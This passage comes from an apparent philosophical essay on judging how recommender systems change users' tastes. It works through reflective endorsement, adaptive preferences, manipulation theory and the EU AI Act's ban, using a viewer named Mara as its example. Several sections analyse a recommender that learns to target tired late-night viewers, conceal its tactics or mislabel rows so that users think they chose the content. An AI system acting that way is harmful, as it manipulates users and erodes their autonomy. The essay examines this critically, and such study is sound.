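| A rival's recommender | 12% | 2 points |

The rows answer different questions, and nothing in the data makes one of them the true effect of the service. Engineers deciding whether to go back to the previous recommender need the second row. If Mara wants to know whether switching to the rival would have spared her the change, she needs the last row, which shows that it would not have. Stray and colleagues recommend replacing the vague claim that a platform "amplified" something with a statement of how much further it reached in one system than it would have in another. Similarly, "The service changed Mara's taste by 30 points"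 is incomplete without "compared with an even mix".

The figures are also averages, and Mara is one person. Chance events can lead similar people to develop different tastes. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which tests AI systems for side effects in an unpredictable simulated world, accounts for chance by using the whole range of outcomes without the system as its baseline. If nearly everyone given the even mix ended up between 25% and 55%, Mara's 10% would be good evidence that the service had affected her. But if many of them also ended up at 10%, she might have come to prefer clips anyway.

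The company can now flag the viewer who asked for clips and never stopped watching them. She picked documentaries 10% of the time at sign-up and still does five years later, but if similar viewers given an even mix now pick them half the time, the service has probably kept her from changing as she otherwise would have. Neither she nor Mara has yet told the company what she thinks of this. If Mara says she is glad the service introduced her to clips, the 30 points are no reason to take the clips away.

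## Judging by reflective endorsement

On one view, a changed taste is acceptable if the person would endorse it after considering it with the relevant information and without pressure. Mara's gladness matters on this view. The standard allows people to change without treating every departure from a baseline as suspect.

Philosophers have used reflective endorsement to judge both whether a taste is a person's own (a question of autonomy, or self-government) and whether it is good for her (a question of welfare). Arguments for the first use may not support the second.

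### Wanting to want something

The modern discussion starts with Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. If she also wants that first-order desire to be her will, she has a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

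Frankfurt distinguishes addicts by their attitudes toward their own craving. The unwilling addict wants to be free of his craving, so he acts against his own will when he takes the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. A woman who watches clips every night could resemble any of the three. She may wish she wanted to read instead, she may like being someone who laughs at clips, or she may never have considered whether she wants the desire to watch them.

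The willing addict still lacks something because, as Scanlon explains, he would have the craving whatever he thought of it, so it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on it. We therefore need to ask both whether Mara approves of liking clips and whether she would like them any less if she didn't.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, argues that a desire doesn't in itself give a person a reason to act. "What it gives him is a problem", which is whether to identify with the desire or reject it. Frankfurt imagines suddenly feeling an urge to kill a son he loves. The urge gives him no reason to do so, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh. If the same holds for a video that Mara can't resist but wishes she could, its pull on her is no reason at all to show it to her. A company that accepted this argument would give taps on such videos no weight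 in its ranking formula, though most companies would probably give them a low weight.

For Frankfurt, identifying with a desire doesn't require much thought. People usually do it by default, and they may accept a desire in "weary resignation" as well as with enthusiasm. Identification depends on the person's present attitude to the desire, not on where it came from, so a taste that a recommender produced can be entirely Mara's own.

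He distinguishes accepting a desire from caring about its object. Someone may accept an impulse to flick away a crumb but not mind if the impulse vanished. Caring about something means wanting to go on wanting it. If Mara would be just as content to lose her taste for clips, she accepts the taste but doesn't care about clips, and her approval gives the company little reason to preserve the taste.

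### Endorsement as self-government

Other philosophers have tried to explain why a person's reflective approval should have authority over her other desires. Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that because people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, the impulse becomes a reason only if they endorse it on reflection. They decide by consulting their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as a good friend or a scientist. Mara might approve of clips because she sends the best ones to her sister every night, and being close to her sister is part of who she is.

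Michael Bratman's account relies on plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he stresses how far the motives of self-governing people conform to their policies. Some of these policies concern what to count as a reason. Mara might treat "it will make me laugh" as reason enough to watch something on a Friday, but not on the night before an early shift. If so, she governs herself when she watches clips on Friday, even if she gives no thought to any particular clip. A policy also organizes her life over time, which a passing feeling of approval can't do.

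Endorsement on reflection doesn't guarantee that the reflection is free. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman who was brought up to believe that women should be subordinate to men. When she reflects on her life, she judges it good and approves of her submissiveness. Her desires agree with her higher-order values, but those values came from the same upbringing.

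Gerald Dworkin (1981) answers with a further condition in *The Concept of Autonomy*. He holds that people are autonomous only if they identify with the influences that motivate them and the process of identification meets certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his term for this condition, "procedural independence", which requires that nothing influence the identification so as to make it "in some way alien to the individual". If the service had spent six months showing Mara videos that mocked people who watch documentaries, this condition would make her approval of her new taste doubtful, even if it was sincere.

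### A taste of one's own that is bad for one

People can endorse tastes that harm them. Suppose a man becomes devoted to videos about day trading, approves of his devotion and loses his savings. The taste may be as much his own as any taste could be. Frankfurt did not intend his account of identification as a test of welfare, and he says that a person can be content with who he is and still live with terrible suffering, disappointment and failure.

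The reverse can happen too. If a health app secretly taught a patient to enjoy walking, she might be better off but not regard the preference as her own once she found out. Anyone who judges recommenders by endorsement therefore has to decide whether a user's "yes" should show that the change was good for her, that the new preference is her own, or both.

Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describe a related division among theories of autonomy. In internalist theories, such as Frankfurt's, autonomy depends on whether a person acts on motives she recognises as her own. In externalist theories, it depends on whether she can respond to good reasons, including reasons she may not see. Bonicalzi and colleagues associate internalist theories with a person's true self and externalist ones with her true interest. They point out that on Frankfurt's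 view an addict may count as autonomous so long as he wants to be guided by his craving, which they find implausible. But they take neither side, because they think ordinary self-government involves both.

A recommender reduces users' internalist autonomy when it persuades them to act on motives they would not have endorsed with enough time and mental energy. It reduces their externalist autonomy when it bypasses their thinking. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that suggestions that fit a user's interests can strengthen both kinds of autonomy, so influence alone does not prove harm.

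### What a better-informed Mara would want for her

Philosophers have turned endorsement into a test of welfare by asking what a person would endorse if he were better informed and reasoned better. Peter Railton argued in papers published in 1986 that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

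The informed version acts as an adviser on the ordinary person's life. We therefore have to ask what the informed Mara would want the actual Mara, who knows little about octopuses and comes home tired, to enjoy. Asking what the informed Mara would like to watch herself wouldn't help, because she would already know everything about octopuses and might be bored by a documentary on them. Carroll and colleagues' ideal of natural preference shifts concerned the tastes an omniscient person would develop, and those could suit an ordinary viewer badly.

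David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) is closer to Frankfurt. Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which he takes to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Mara would therefore have to imagine clearly what it is like to be someone who loves clips, on good evenings and on bad ones. Knowing the average number of minutes people spend on them would not be enough. Lewis was giving a theory of value in general, so using it to judge one viewer's welfare extends his view.

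Frankfurt notes that his account might need to refer to what people would care about if they were properly acquainted with it. He leaves the question open but says his theory could easily accommodate the change.

### Preferences about preferences in recommenders

Ashton and Franklin bring this tradition to recommenders. Their term for a second-order preference is a meta-preference, and they combine it with the first-order reaction as follows:

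| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having that reaction | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having that reaction | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

The author who wishes he liked mushrooms belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, as does someone who hates exercise but wishes they didn't. Both would welcome a recommender that led them to enjoy what they now dislike.

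They usefully distinguish regretting a present taste from wanting a different one in future. They call a preference about one's future preferences a conative preference, and observe that someone with a guilty pleasure doesn't necessarily want to lose it. Mara may be embarrassed that she loves videos of cats falling off shelves and still be dismayed if a service made her stop loving them. A company that asked only whether she was proud of the taste could wrongly conclude that she wanted to lose it.

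Ashton and Franklin also claim that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A new fast-food restaurant across the road may change what a person wants for lunch without changing her wish to be someone who eats well, though a chronic illness might change that too. If they are right, meta-preferences are a more stable standard than clicks for judging a recommender. But they take the claim from philosophical work on changing selves, and their example is about food. It does not establish that a wish to like documentaries would be as stable under years of recommendations.

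### Hao and Farah

Endorsement can also go wrong because people misunderstand themselves. Brown focuses on two of several dimensions of authenticity. Volitional alignment is agreement between a person's first- and second-order desires, much as in Frankfurt. Self-understanding is knowing what those second-order desires are, or gaining enough self-knowledge to form good ones. A recommender that learns from behaviour tends to work against alignment, since two viewers can pause on the same video for twelve seconds with opposite opinions of it. But it can help with self-understanding.

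Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his twenties and whose attraction to men has never played a large part in his life. He notices that much of what he sees online is aimed at LGBTQ+ people, concludes that he must behave like one of them, and begins to want to explore his bisexuality. In a real case, online recommendations led the journalist Ellie House to realise that she was bisexual. Brown sees both changes as steps towards being oneself, although they would look like departures if judged by the person's initial tastes.

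The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to people learning about their own minds from algorithms. Doyle argues that these algorithms infer what an individual is like from data about groups, and that someone who accepts their conclusions has stopped making up her own mind. Brown replies that the recommendations prompted questions that only Hao and House could answer, and that neither of them simply accepted an algorithm's conclusion.

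But Hao may be wrong about why he sees these posts. If he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with a large LGBTQ+ population, the recommender may be responding to his address. The mistake does him little harm, since he already knew he was bisexual. It does more harm to Farah, another of Brown's characters. She lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, and the recommender shows her posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because of her location. Farah thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim, so the posts annoy her, and she decides that she must be behaving like a conservative. She redoubles her efforts to find progressive friends and sees less of her relatives.

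Farah would say that she endorses her new priorities, and she has thought about them. But her thinking rests on a false belief about herself, which she formed partly because she couldn't see how the recommender worked. So reflective endorsement requires some knowledge of the software. Bonicalzi and colleagues warn that this knowledge may be hard to provide, because explanations that users find easy to follow can be convincing but inaccurate about what the system did.

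They also describe how the labels themselves might change people. A recommender puts a user in a category and shows her more of what fits it, which may in time lead her to see herself as a devoted follower of a kind of news she never cared much about. But people often invent explanations for their own choices, so a recommender's record may sometimes be more accurate than the user's idea of herself.

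### Where reflection stops

If we judge a first-order desire by a second-order one, we need to ask what gives the second-order desire its authority. Perhaps Mara approves of liking clips only because she wants to seem easy-going, and she may disapprove of that motive. We could judge the second-order desire by a third-order one, but then we would need a fourth to judge the third.

Gary Watson pressed this objection in 1975. Frankfurt had said that a person ends the series by making a decisive commitment to a desire. Watson replied, in a passage quoted in Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, that simply forbidding the climb to higher orders is arbitrary. Frankfurt later admitted that his talk of commitment had been "terribly obscure". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he next answered that a person is satisfied with a motive when she feels no restlessness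 or resistance towards it. Satisfaction requires no further desire, so the series can end there.

But people can lack resistance for poor reasons. Someone too tired to mind what she is watching is satisfied in this sense, and a feed that never pauses gives her few occasions to become restless. Watson's own theory avoids the problem by relying on judgements of worth. If Mara judges that an hour of clips is worth having, she can give reasons and check them, and she doesn't need another desire to back them up. Sarah Buss has argued that theories of this kind also face a vicious regress. *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) defends Watson's version against her argument.

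*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) separates structural replies to the regress, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, from procedural ones, such as Dworkin's, and finds difficulties in both. But the regress is a smaller problem for judging recommenders than for a theory of the self. Mara can stop when more thought would no longer change her answer, as people do when they decide whether to move house, even if she hasn't reached a highest order. A decision isn't arbitrary just because someone could have questioned it once more.

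### Approval that the service produced

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a more serious problem. A recommender required to follow people's meta-preferences could try to change those too, so that they allowed whatever it did next. They say nobody knows how easy this would be. It could even happen without any plan. A service that rewards videos that praise relaxing and not judging yourself may produce approving viewers simply because such videos are popular.

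Frankfurt would accept the result. He thinks that if a person is wholehearted about a desire, it doesn't matter whether outside causes or chance made her so. This view has some merit, because everybody's values have outside causes. Parents teach children to be ashamed of cruelty, and few people would call a kind adult inauthentic because she was raised that way.

Those who find Frankfurt's answer too permissive can follow Dworkin and require that the approval be independent. They then have to distinguish influences that undermine reflection from those that shape a mind in the ordinary way. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that it is hard for theories that appeal to a person's history to make this distinction without being arbitrary. Vice also argues that some cases satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and still fall short of autonomy.

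John Christman proposed in 1991 to let the person draw much of that line herself. Roughly, a desire is hers if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to the process, provided that nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. This test handles crude cases well. If Mara found out about the videos mocking documentaries and stopped approving, the service could no longer appeal to her approval. The test is less useful for the woman who believes in her own subordination, because she might study her upbringing in detail and still think it was excellent. Learning about an influence can reveal that a person's approval depended on ignorance, but she will still approve if the influence has shaped the values she uses to judge it.

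### Too many informed standpoints

The idealised theories assume that there is a fact about what a fully informed Mara would want for her actual self. David Sobel disputed this in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). Much of the relevant information is about what different lives are like from the inside, and Sobel doubted that one person could take it all in. If the informed Mara samples the lives one after another, her earlier experiences affect how she experiences the later ones. An Amish life feels different to someone who has never known the alternatives than to someone who has just come from a city. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, it isn't clear that she could keep them all in mind and compare them fairly, or that there is only one way to compare them.

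Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds that people need certain traits to appreciate certain lives. An adviser with the temperament to enjoy solitude may be unable to appreciate living in a crowded house. If we changed the adviser enough to appreciate every life, the actual person could reasonably ask why the opinion of someone so unlike her should decide what is good for her.

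These arguments are strong against the claim that a person's whole good depends on one all-knowing adviser, but weaker when the comparison is small. Mara has enjoyed both documentaries and clips, remembers both, and doesn't need to know what it is like to live as an Amish farmer to choose between them. She needs only enough information to correct the mistakes she is likely to make about her evenings.

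Even so, if she spends a week on documentaries and then a week on clips, she may approve of whichever came last, and an answer that depends on the order of the weeks isn't much of an endorsement. The service can rely on her answer only if it is the same in either order. Otherwise, there may be no fact about what she would endorse, and the result should be "undecided". This would be more common for religious or political changes, because a new faith or political outlook can alter how a person weighs everything else. Farah's case is closer to these changes than to a choice of videos.

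### Pleasures that nobody examines

People rightly enjoy many things without examining them, such as a video of a panda sneezing. If every pleasure needed a considered justification, a service judged by endorsement would fill up with things that sound worthwhile when users are asked about them, and users would enjoy it less.

The standard concerns what Mara would say if she thought about it, so she doesn't have to think about it while she watches. She can also endorse a kind of evening without endorsing each item in it. If she values having an hour in which nothing matters, she has a good reason to welcome silly clips, and she can have a policy, in Bratman's sense, of making room for that hour in her life.

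The objection that reflection can be less trustworthy than desire is harder to answer. One exercise in the Pomona College notes is to think of a case in which someone would be freer acting on a desire she wishes she didn't have. An obvious example is a man taught to despise his attraction to men. On reflection he disowns the desire, but most of us would say the fault lies in his reflection. This case is a problem for Brown's volitional alignment, which locates the person "we really are" in second-order desires even when they don't guide what we do.

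A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog offers a speculative explanation of why second-order desires seem so authoritative. When people reject an urge on reflection, the rest of us usually think the urge is bad too, so we agree that it isn't part of who they are. In the unusual cases where we think the urge is good, we no longer agree. If that is right, our confidence in reflection depends partly on our own values.

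Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that all theories of autonomy based on endorsement have difficulty with people who are authentically alienated from themselves. A simple example of the general problem is someone who deliberately eats a Twinkie but may think poorly of himself for doing so. Killmister proposes recognising two distinct forms of endorsement, both of which contribute to autonomy.

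These cases count against removing a taste just because a user says they disapprove of it. When Mara says she wishes she didn't like clips, it matters whether she is tired of losing her evenings or has absorbed somebody else's contempt for light entertainment. Better information may help her tell which it is, as it would help Farah, but it won't always.

### What "would endorse on reflection" leaves open

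The phrase "would endorse on reflection" is incomplete, just as "changed Mara's taste by 30 points" was without a baseline. A complete claim has the form "person P, reflecting at time t with information I and free from pressure, would prefer to have taste A rather than taste B."

P should be Mara herself, with some errors corrected. The average user and the company's designers may think clips are a waste of time, but their opinions don't determine what she would endorse. Improving her more may make her judgement better, but it also makes it less obvious that the judgement is still hers. That is a reason to keep the improvements small in a test of autonomy. Larger improvements are easier to justify in a test of welfare, since Lonnie's ignorance about dehydration doesn't benefit him.

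When Mara is asked matters because she may answer differently in January than in July, and it isn't obvious which answer should count more. Even on the same day, she may answer differently at midnight, while the next clip loads, than at breakfast.

The relevant information includes what her evenings are like, what the new taste has displaced, and how the service contributed to it. She needs to grasp these things vividly enough to respond to them, so a notice in the terms of service that recommendations may influence her preferences wouldn't be enough.

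The comparison is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose that Mara has looked through six months of her own history, tried a month of even screens, and learned how users like her fared on other feeds. One Sunday morning she considers her present taste, by which she picks documentaries 10% of the time, against four alternatives:

| Alternative to her present taste | What Mara would choose on reflection |
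|---|---|
| Not enjoying clips at all | Her present taste |
| Her taste in her first weeks (60% documentaries) | Undecided |
| The taste an even mix would have given her (40% documentaries) | The alternative |
| Enjoying clips as she does now and documentaries as she used to | The alternative, without hesitation |

A company that asked Mara only about the first row could accurately report that she endorses her new taste, while a critic who asked only about the third could accurately report that she rejects it. The last row shows that she regrets losing her patience for long films but doesn't mind having learned to enjoy short ones. The 10% figure couldn't show this because it measures only which of the two she prefers. The best response is to leave her clips alone and help her find documentaries she might enjoy again. Aiming only to satisfy her present taste, or only to restore her old one,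 would not have led to this response.

If her reflection was free, these answers are good evidence of which parts of the change she accepts as her own. They are weaker evidence about her welfare, since she could be wrong about what the clips do to her sleep or her friendships. She might also continue to like clips but object to how she came to like them, for instance if she learned that the service introduced them late at night because tired viewers rarely choose anything else.

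## Judging by how the change came about or what it does for the person

Mara might object when she learns that the service introduced her to clips at night because she was tired. She might not mind, but that would be weak evidence in favor of the change if the service had spent six months teaching her not to judge how she spends her evenings. Some philosophers therefore hold that present approval is not enough, and ask how a preference came about. Others ask what a preference does for the person who has it, regardless of how she acquired it.

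### Approval that somebody arranged

The philosopher Alfred Mele's best-known example concerns two academics. Ann works extremely hard because over many years she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as able but prefers a more relaxed life. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires psychologists who secretly give Beth the same values as Ann overnight. Beth wakes up wanting to work all day, and when she reflects on her new devotion, she approves of it wholeheartedly.

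If autonomy depends only on a person's present attitudes, Beth is as autonomous as Ann. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that internalist theories usually accept this result, but Mele rejects it. In his view, Ann formed her values through her ability to assess them and decide which to keep, while the psychologists bypassed that ability in Beth, who can't now get rid of her new values.

*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* takes the opposite view of moral responsibility, arguing that how a person acquired her values is largely irrelevant. That may be right about blame. If Beth neglects a sick friend to finish an article, the friend can reasonably resent it. But the dean can't defend what he did by pointing out how contented she is. Similarly, a company can't defend changing its users' preferences by citing their approval.

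John Christman's test is whether a person would have resisted a desire had she attended to how it developed. It has the same problem with Beth as with the woman brought up to believe in her own subordination. In a 2007 version, the test is whether she would feel alienated from the desire after sustained reflection on its history, but Beth would reflect using the values the dean paid to have instilled in her.

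One way to avoid this problem is to find out beforehand what a person thinks of the method. Franklin and colleagues use the term "preference-change preference" for a preference about how one's preferences form, which they distinguish from a preference about which tastes to have. Mara could want to like short animation but not want anyone to give her that taste while she is half asleep.

Mele's case is also much more extreme than anything a recommender does. Mara's taste changed over months, she partly noticed it happening, and she could probably lose it again. If bypassing comes in degrees, a video service may do a little of what the dean did without making its users anything like Beth.

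### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour grapes*, uses the story to question utilitarianism, which in the form he discusses judges an outcome by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, keeping the grapes from the fox costs him nothing. But he stopped wanting them because he believed he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. (The term has nothing to do with software that adapts to its users.)

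A video service can put its users in a similar position. If Mara has to scroll past fourteen clips to find each documentary, she may start to think documentaries are dull, though she hasn't watched one for weeks. The company can then defend the layout by saying she doesn't want documentaries. Unlike the fox, she can still search for one, but few people search for something they have decided is dull.

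Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone deliberately shapes her wants to fit her circumstances. Suppose Mara takes a job with only ten-minute breaks for a year and sets out to learn to enjoy short films. She has adapted to her options as much as the fox has, but she did so knowingly, whereas he adapted without noticing, or "behind his back" in Elster's phrase.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three explanations in Elster for why that difference matters, and rejects each as it stands. The first is that the fox's change is "purely causal", but deliberate planning has causes too. The second is that the fox's change is unconscious, but hunger and tiredness also arise unconsciously and nobody thinks they threaten autonomy. The third is that drives shape the fox's preferences, while preferences about preferences shape a planner's. Colburn answers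 with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose wish to have only obedient desires makes her suppress, without realising it, her dislike of washing the dishes. That wish may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

Colburn's own answer is that the fox's preference has a covert explanation, one that would stop being the explanation if he knew about it. The fox can't think "I call these grapes sour because I can't reach them" and go on believing they are sour for that reason. Colburn borrows a second example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. Viewers who learn about the frames may still want ice cream, but they will either have found another reason to want it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving.

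This gives us a usable test of a taste that a recommender has helped to form. We tell the user why she has the taste and see whether that explanation still holds once she knows it. "You like these clips because they make you laugh, and we showed you a lot of them" still holds. But suppose the service showed Mara only its most tedious documentaries, and she concluded that she had outgrown documentaries. Once she knows about the selection, she can't keep that opinion on the same grounds. Colburn claims only that a preference must be free of covert influence to be independent, so passing the test doesn't prove that a taste is fully her own.

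### Hidden influence and open temptation

Nobody is trying to influence Colburn's fox, but users of a recommender often suspect that somebody is trying to influence them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. They distinguish it from persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's judgement and leaves the choice to her, and from coercion, which openly removes every acceptable option but one. A coerced person can explain exactly why she acted, but a manipulated person can't, because she doesn't understand what influenced her. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulation can cost people money, but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy.

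Two of the examples in Susser and colleagues' paper concern a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one, friends parade excellent martinis in front of him. He knows what they are doing, so if he gives in, the decision is his. In the other, friends who want to keep him sober post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know he will see them. He decides not to drink and believes the idea was his own. Susser and colleagues say that only the second group manipulated him, even though he agrees that he is better off.

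An influence can count as open even if people don't know the psychology behind it. Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can say what has to be disclosed, and asks whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain why they work. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers can guess roughly what the pictures are for. An influence is hidden when it violates an assumption people can usually rely on, as the pictures would if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for them to turn smokers into drinkers. So a video service can avoid manipulating people without publishing its ranking formula. Mara assumes that the service shows her clips because it expects her to like them, and the service has to make sure this is roughly true.

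Other philosophers don't think manipulation has to be hidden. According to Robert Noggle, people manipulate others by moving their beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, desires should aim at what we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Tempting someone openly can therefore be manipulative. Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tries to make a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues answer that if she can't resist, he has coerced her, and if she can resist but doesn't, he has persuaded her with bad reasons.

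That answer is too simple for a video feed. Someone may know that the next clip starts by itself to keep her watching, dislike this, and still watch for another hour. Nobody has threatened her, and it would be odd to say that reasons, even bad ones, persuaded her. Noggle's account fits her better, because the service has made her want something she has little reason to want at one in the morning. But to apply his account we have to know what she has reason to want, so it is no longer purely a test of process. Susser and colleagues could agree that the service wrongs her without calling it manipulation, but under either label, a company can exploit its users even if it discloses everything.

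### Five ways to give someone a taste

Suppose the service's operators want Mara to enjoy short animation. They could offer her a two-minute introduction that explains how an animator uses a few lines to make a character look heavy or tired. The introduction teaches her by giving her something to look for, and it works better if she is aware of it.

The recommender could instead put one animated film in her list each evening. This exposure gives her no reasons, but she can try the films and stop, and she expects a video service to suggest things. Without such exposure, users would discover only what they asked for.

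Repetition is harder to judge, because people usually don't notice the mere-exposure effect. But someone who plays a difficult album ten times because she expects it to grow on her is using the effect deliberately, as a small piece of character planning. If Mara never chose the repetition and believes that animation has simply got better, her taste is closer to the fox's. The service could remedy that by telling her how often it has been showing her animated films and offering to show fewer.

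The service might also learn that after midnight Mara accepts whatever plays next, and save its animated films for then. This exploits a weakness and targets her in particular. Susser and colleagues think such targeting makes a hidden influence more effective and more worrying. The service could also conceal what it was doing by putting the films in a row labelled "Because you asked for documentaries", so that she would believe she was getting what she had requested.

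Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, proposes a criterion that helps with the cases in the middle. She judges whether a change of values is legitimate by how it came about, and largely by how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. In each of her examples, someone comes to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something in the music, so he listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender repeatedly suggests videos about it. Ammann finds Daniel's change largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate, but thinks Finley's has elements of both. Finley didn't go looking for jazz, the company's financial interests shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive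 viewing, but Finley could have stopped far more easily than Elsa.

The ability to stop can't be essential in every case. People sometimes choose a change because they won't be able to back out halfway, as Ulysses did. But Mara made no such choice, so it is fair to ask whether she could see what was happening and had a working control.

Ammann's criterion also rules out some influences that leave a person's values unchanged. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The viewer who asked for clips still watched little else five years later. If she had been growing curious about longer films and the service kept ranking them low, she may have a complaint that it prevented a legitimate change.

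### Can software manipulate anyone?

A system trained to increase viewing over several months could learn to target tired viewers without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Sparr distinguishes influence that a recommender learns because it happens to raise engagement from cases of explicit manipulation, where designers reward the system for moving people's opinions in a chosen direction.

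Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intention. They argue that people expect accidents and forces they don't notice to affect them, but don't expect anyone to be secretly meddling with their decisions. On Noggle's account, manipulators lead people away from what the manipulators believe to be ideal, and a ranking model presumably has no beliefs about what Mara ought to want. Anne Barnhill's variant replaces the manipulator's beliefs with the target's own interests, so a model wouldn't need such beliefs to count as manipulative.

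Bonicalzi and colleagues describe a traditional view in which computers have only the aims they inherit from the people who make and run them. In a second view, a modern system is a goal-directed agent because it has a model of its surroundings and succeeds when the user acts as its priorities require. Even if the second view is right, having a goal in this sense falls well short of intending to hide something. The software may conceal its tactic from Mara only in the sense that its training never rewarded it for telling her.

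We can judge the company before settling the question about the software. Susser and colleagues also have a category, manipulative practices, for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They introduced it because it is often impossible to prove that an attempt succeeded, but it is also useful here. If engineers see in their data that the recommender saves a certain kind of clip for the hours when people stop choosing, and leave it running because viewing has gone up, the company has adopted the practice. Before the engineers could have known, the company may have been careless at worst.

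Judging the taste is simpler, because Colburn's test applies even without a manipulator, as in the case of the fox. If Mara's opinion of documentaries depends on her not knowing how the service selected them, it lacks independence whether a person planned the selection, the software arrived at it or a bug caused it.

### What the EU's ban covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, forbids AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The clause in the 2021 draft, which Franklin and colleagues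 quote, was narrower, covering only subliminal techniques used to distort behaviour and only physical or psychological harm.

The final text of the EU AI Act covers effects as well as aims, so it applies to some distortions that nobody intended. It is less clear whether a tactic that software learned during training counts as "purposefully manipulative". A separate clause bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it doesn't list tiredness late at night.

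The ban concerns behaviour and decisions, and doesn't mention preferences. A changed taste therefore matters only if it leads to a harmful decision, so gradual change is hard to bring under the ban. While Mara was acquiring her taste, each decision to let another clip play was trivial. Now that she has it, she chooses clips knowingly and gets what she wants, so her decisions are hard to describe as impaired. According to the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time, which might bring her case under the ban if she had lost months of sleep. If she had lost only her patience for long films, regulators probably wouldn't call that significant harm. The clause covers the worst methods when they lead to serious damage, but it doesn't address most of the questions about Mara's tastes.

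### What the taste does for her

The other way to judge an adapted preference is by what it does for the person, regardless of its history. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes Elster's objection that such preferences aren't autonomous from that of the capability theorists Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who assess how well a life is going by what the person is able to do and be. A person who has adapted to deprivation may report that she is content, and LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as a commonly given reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of wellbeing.

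In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes women in Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but felt no anger about it until a government programme showed them they could expect better. She judges such preferences against a list of central capabilities, which includes health, practical reason and friendship. The list also includes play. A life without time for it would lack something too, so her view does not justify replacing silly clips with documentaries.

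Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), counts a preference as adaptive only if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions bad for her flourishing, and is one she might be persuaded to change if she examined it and her conditions improved. She doesn't assume that people with such preferences lack autonomy. A woman may accept an unequal marriage after careful thought because every alternative open to her is worse.

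Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who comes to love chess after a knee injury ends her football career has adapted to what is possible, and it would be cruel to tell her that her love of chess is suspect. Bruckner separates worthy adaptive preferences from unworthy ones by the person's own appraisal of them. This test supports the chess player's preference, but it doesn't resolve the worry about Beth, because she also appraises her new values very favorably.

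Critics can also charge a theory of flourishing with paternalism, because it lets outsiders, including the company, declare that a contented person is wrong about her own life. H. E. Baber adds that the women in Nussbaum's examples don't actually prefer their conditions, since they would choose something better if they knew about it and could have it. We can therefore explain what is wrong without overruling anyone's preferences. Khader replies to the paternalism charge that suspicion about a preference is a reason to talk to the person and improve her options, but never a reason to simply override her.

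Limited in this way, the content view is of little use to a company judging Mara's change from documentaries to clips, because neither taste threatens her basic flourishing. It is more useful for judging a taste for videos that encourage starvation diets, since a user's sincere approval and a perfectly open process would not make that taste good for her.

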